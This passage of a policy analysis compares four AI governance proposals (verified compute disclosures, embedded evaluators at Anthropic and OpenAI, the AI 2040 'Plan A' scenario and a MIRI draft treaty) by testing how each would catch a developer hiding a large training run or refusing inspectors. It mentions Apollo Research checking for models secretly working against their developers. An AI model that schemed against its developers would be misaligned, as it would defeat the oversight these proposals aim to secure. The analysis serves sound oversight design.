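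The Institute for Progress also argues that managing very rapid AI progress will be impossible without a state authority that industry, other governments and both political parties trust. Limits on the regulator's ability to misuse its power are one way to earn that trust. The regulator could publish every refusal and every halt after a short delay, with the reasons, so that outsiders could see whether it treated one developer more harshly than the rest. Congress could also make the power to halt clusters expire every few years unless renewed, but a developer that expected the power to lapse might refuse inspectors and wait.

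## Four complete proposals compared

Four proposals from late 2025 and 2026 combine records, checks and consequences in complete systems. Two depend mainly on developers' consent, while the other two depend on a deal between the United States and China, after which each government would have to impose the rules on its own companies. Each proposal can be tested on the four developers, though none was written for them. Suppose one of them secretly trains a model above 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s, another refuses to let inspectors into a registered cluster, and the other two comply.

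### Publishing how a company divides its compute

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD), in which a developer publishes how it divides its computing power. The disclosures could show rivals that the developer had slowed its research without revealing what the research was. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) presents them as a first step towards "pacing", which means delaying the arrival of AI at any given level of capability.

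In Dean and Larsen's procedure, each company logs every job its chips run, with the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the time, and the employee or customer account responsible. For research jobs, the log also points to the code and datasets. For customers' queries, it records which model answered and whether the output is later used in training. The company converts the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts them into categories using both AI and human judgment. Work that makes models more capable counts as capabilities work even if it also makes them safer. The company then publishes each category's share of the total, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks the figures.

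Their sample disclosure looks like this:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the output later used in training | 2% |
| Idle chips | 7% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |

Capabilities take 66% if the customer work that feeds into training is included. In the example of a company that has slowed down, capabilities take 20% and customers get 51%.

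OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, 20% of them (340,000) could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in less than nine days. A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research therefore limits how much of that research a company can do, but not the size of its largest run. The cap also loosens as the company buys more chips. If the company's chip stock grew 2.6-fold a year, like the world's, capabilities research at 20% would return to its original scale after about 15 months.

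Lifland prefers to limit research compute because delaying only the large runs leaves researchers free to keep improving their methods. The unused improvements accumulate and could produce a sudden jump once the runs go ahead. That is a fair criticism of the four developers' rule, which covers nothing below 10^26 FLOP. But a company can't easily dispute how many operations a run took, whereas Dean and Larsen concede that capabilities research is hard to define crisply.

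### What supports the 6% figure

Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version of VCAD is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to evade it. A company could label capabilities work as something else, or get the work done on computers outside the audit. Both can happen without a deliberate lie if staff lean towards the more convenient label. Lifland adds that a company might do its research with a rival's publicly available model, and the rival's records would show it only as another customer.

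Dean and Larsen argue that, with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under this pressure. VCAD was still a proposal when they wrote, so the figure is a forecast of how well the measures would work, not a result from past audits.

Random sampling could support part of it. Each disclosure would describe perhaps 30 projects from the non-capabilities category, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. If 6% of the compute in that category were mislabelled, one disclosure would have an 84% chance of including at least one mislabelled project, and two in a row would have a 98% chance. Somebody would still have to recognise the project as mislabelled from the company's own description. The sample also comes from the company's own log, so it cannot reveal jobs or chips that the company left out. Lifland treats these as separate problems and thinks nearly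 every pacing proposal needs auditors to verify a company's stock of chips as well as how it uses them.

The size of the 6% error also depends on what it is a percentage of. If it is 6% of all the company's compute, the error for OpenAI's stock at the end of 2025 is 102,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the cluster in the example. The audit could then be as accurate as promised and still miss the whole 29-day run. If it is 6% of a capabilities share that makes up 20% of the total, the error is about 20,000 H100-equivalents, which would take almost five months to complete the same run. An audit with the first error would be far too inaccurate to enforce the four developers' rule, but one with the second would be useful.

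*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, which is about agreements between states, says that checking only aggregates, such as a model's total training FLOP or the split between training and inference, will probably not be enough. Two companies with the same split could be doing very different work.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the disclosures where false statements carry a penalty. They would start with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and move as soon as possible to financial filings or a dedicated law. SB 53 is a weak starting point because its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is even lower than the New York fine, which would barely deter a valuable run. Financial filings would also make companies liable to investors. Companies that also agreed among themselves to cap research would risk an antitrust case. Holland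 & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that existing protections, including the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, only partly cover such agreements.

### Evaluators inside the company

The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 would look at much more than compute shares. Both companies described the evaluators' access as similar to an employee's, but by December they had interpreted the promise very differently.

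Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had brought in six people from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they received company hardware, office space and broadly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without approval, though Anthropic may remove limited categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture.

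UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that METR may describe what kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees with the removal. METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic compared METR to the inspectors whom regulators keep permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison is generous, because a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot dismiss its inspectors.

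OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will look for signs that models are secretly working against their developers, and Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement-learning run and its monitoring. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the work also supports its commitments under the White House Accord.

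The terms are easiest to compare side by side:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Announced 15 October | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of internal risk teams | Agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models and selected tests |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Mainly staff whom OpenAI has approved | An OpenAI contact handles disagreements |
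| Limits on publishing | Narrow categories of redaction | OpenAI may withhold confidential evidence | OpenAI may request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to give it and approves the staff who take part. Transluce takes no payment. It will send an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

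Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

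Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that nobody in the programme could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. That conclusion is hard to avoid because one of the partners says the same about its own access.

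At the start of December, there was little evidence by which to judge the evaluators. In late November, METR's list of publications still included no report labelled as the work of its embedded team. In a separate investigation, published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had given METR unreleased test results and let it interview researchers, but then redacted much of the report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained in a post, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that revealing the causes of the speedup would give others a roadmap for going faster. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that the redactions covered some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

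McCandlish's reason is good, but it shows a problem for rivals. They learned that Anthropic was accelerating, which may push them to hurry, but they could not check the evidence. A finding that Anthropic had stayed below a fixed limit would have reassured them more, while also revealing less.

METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could compare them in a way that neither company can. It could also leak both companies' secrets. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

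None of OpenAI's four partners has the job of counting chips or adding up training compute. METR will study the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, but it relies on OpenAI to say which run that is.

### Plan A

Plan A, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in *AI 2040* in July 2026, assumes that no leading company will slow down alone. *AI 2040* recommends the scenario's policies but does not predict that governments will adopt them. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives in 2040 instead of about 2030.

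Under the deal, chip factories, chip buyers and data centres register and accept inspections. Companies publish their AI research, including records of how they train models, so that dozens of firms around the world can catch up with the leaders. Either government can trigger a halt in AI computing. The scenario calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine in which each side refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return.

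Publishing all research would remove much of the conflict between inspection and secrecy, because inspectors cannot leak methods that everyone already knows. But the leading developer would have to give up its lead. A developer that cheated would also benefit, because it could read everything its rivals publish and add its own secret improvements.

The plan depends on the deal coming in time and on governments finding 98.5% of existing chips. The deal comes only a year before AI would otherwise have automated all AI research, and the scenario describes the plan as succeeding "only in the nick of time". If automation came two years earlier, there would be no deal to slow it. The authors put the arrival of smarter-than-human AI anywhere from one to ten years away, so they can't be confident that 2029 is soon enough. Even if governments did find 98.5% of chips, the missing 1.5% would exceed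 five million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029 at the growth rate given earlier.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected instead that researchers might discover and publish a method efficient enough to create superintelligence on modest hardware, and that controls on large data centres could not prevent this. He wanted governments to restrict the spread of new AI techniques. One of the plan's authors replied that such restrictions would have some benefits but would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The author was open to a stricter version if governments supported it.

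Another reader pointed out a problem with keeping the methods secret. If only Washington and Beijing knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it in a covert project without the other noticing. The risk depends largely on how much of the progress in algorithms requires large amounts of compute. One commenter thought the share was about 90%, which would make Plan A much safer, but gave no evidence. The plan tries to slow progress in algorithms, but it also lets the stock of chips grow, so any breakthrough that still happened would have more hardware to run on.

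### The MIRI agreement

The draft treaty cited in earlier sections is stricter than Plan A. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025, aims to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people continue to use existing AI.

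The proposal bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval, and inspectors check that they use only permitted methods. Smaller runs are unrestricted. An unmonitored site may have at most 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025. This limit would affect many university laboratories but not ordinary computers.

Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips using the methods already described for hidden clusters. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, because the proposal considers remote checks too unreliable. It also rejects voluntary registration, because some owners would refuse and each side would assume the other was hiding chips even if it wasn't.

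The agreement would restrict research as well as training. The authors estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP could match today's runs of 10^24 FLOP in a little over four years, and inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips. The authors conclude that without limits on research, any tolerable monitoring system would last only a few years. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could check on them through interviews and whistleblowers. That would intrude on people's lives much more than counting chips, and the authors say they are "not excited" by the prospect.

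Penalties start with diplomatic pressure, economic sanctions and visa bans. Governments could then take other steps to disrupt a dangerous project. The authors accept that the political will for this does not yet exist, and they propose starting with transparency measures and adding the rest in stages.

### The proposals side by side

| | VCAD | Embedded evaluators | Plan A | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
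| What is registered | Every job, in a company's own log | Nothing | Chip factories, buyers, data centres and training records | Chips, and every site with more than 16 H100-equivalents |
| Who verifies | An outside auditor | Outside groups that the company admits | The two governments | Inspectors and intelligence agencies from the member states |
| What rivals learn | Shares of compute, perhaps every two weeks | Published findings, after redactions | Almost all AI research | Whether others keep to the limits |
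| What a violation costs | Up to $1 million under SB 53, more if financial law applies | Bad publicity | Possibly a halt | Sanctions, visa bans and then stronger measures |
| What happens if the regulator is ignored | The disclosure stops, and nobody can force entry | The company ends the arrangement | Either government can halt AI computing | Unverified chips must stay off, and governments can act against the owner |

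### One developer cheats

A developer can cheat by mislabeling a run on declared chips or by using chips that nobody knows it has.

VCAD is designed to catch false labels, but it works better on small developers than on large ones. A run on 100,000 H100s would use 20% of the compute of a company that has 500,000, and an auditor could hardly overlook it. At a company with 1.7 million, the run would use just under 6%, which is about the margin of error that Dean and Larsen hope to achieve. The biggest developer, which its rivals probably fear most, would therefore have the most room to hide a run. A run on undeclared chips would not appear in the developer's log at all.

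Embedded evaluators might hear about either kind of run from staff. Suppose 20 employees know of it, and each has a 2% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator in the first two weeks. The chance that at least one mentions it is 33%, but it would fall to 4% if the evaluators could speak freely with only two of the 20. A seemingly minor rule about whom evaluators may talk to can therefore remove most of their value in detecting a hidden run. An evaluator at one company also learns nothing about the others, and the September pledges covered only two companies.

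Under Plan A, a false label is risky because the developer must publish records of its training, and outsiders could notice if a released model is better than those records explain. The developer can avoid this scrutiny by keeping the model for its own research. Undeclared chips are the bigger gap, since the example needs only 100,000 chips and the plan's estimate implies that many more are untracked.

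The MIRI agreement makes a hidden cluster itself an offence, so an inspector who finds one does not have to show what it was computing, which is the hardest part of proving a violation. But the agreement's low training limit also raises the reward for hiding a small cluster, which is harder to find than a large one. If rivals cannot train above 10^24 FLOP, a run of 10^25 FLOP is ten times the largest run they are allowed, and 10,000 H100s could finish it in 29 days.

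### Another developer refuses entry

The four systems also differ in how quickly they turn a refusal into a decision.

Under VCAD, the other three developers would know within about two weeks that a disclosure was missing. The 29-day run would then be half finished, and their only possible response would be to suspend their own restraint. The developer might instead keep publishing but exclude the auditor, leaving rivals with figures that nobody had checked.

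METR could immediately announce that its access to Anthropic had ended. Transluce's list of declined requests would also reveal a partial refusal, but the list is due in a report after the six-week pilot, and the example run takes only four weeks. Publicity is the only penalty in both cases.

Plan A and the MIRI agreement both provide for stopping the chips, but they treat refusal of inspection mainly as a matter between states. If an American developer defied its own government, the government would have to act under domestic law, and warrants and appeals would slow it down. A halt under Plan A might also stop the three developers that had let inspectors in. The developer refusing inspection would know that the wider the halt, the less likely a government is to use it against a single developer.

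The MIRI agreement puts inspectors in the building from the start, so a developer that wants privacy must expel them, which everyone would recognise as a breach. But its low limit of 10^24 FLOP leaves little time to respond, since 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would reach it in about seven hours. Inspectors would need to be able to cut the power or the network themselves, because no court or foreign government could react that quickly.

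### Which features change the outcome

Moving single features from one design to another shows what matters better than ranking the four designs does. If VCAD's auditors received chip sellers' records as well as the company's log, undeclared chips would show up as a shortfall in the log, and a developer hiding chips would have to buy them through a front company. This would not reduce the labelling error, so a large developer could still hide a run among its declared chips. Power meters or re-run jobs at its biggest clusters would help detect such a run.

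The most valuable change for evaluators would be to give those at OpenAI the terms METR has at Anthropic, especially free contact with staff. On the figures above, this would raise the chance of hearing about a hidden run from 4% to 33% and require little new hardware or legislation. A developer could still end the arrangement. To address that, the law would have to require developers to admit evaluators and let someone other than the developer stop the training cluster.

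If one developer refuses, a power to stop only its cluster would work better than the halt in Plan A, because the three that complied would lose nothing. The MIRI agreement's rule that unverified chips stay off could work the same way at a single site. If a domestic regulator applied the rule only to clusters above 10,000 H100s, a developer could still keep its methods private, but it would have to leave the chips idle while it argued about access.

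Sharing more information with rivals helps less in these two cases than one might expect. Plan A opens almost all research to them and VCAD gives them figures every two weeks, but neither reveals a cluster missing from the records or gives an inspector access to a site. The two compliant developers would gain more from a short statement that an independent party had counted the chips, provided the regulator had the power to stop any cluster whose operator refused the count.
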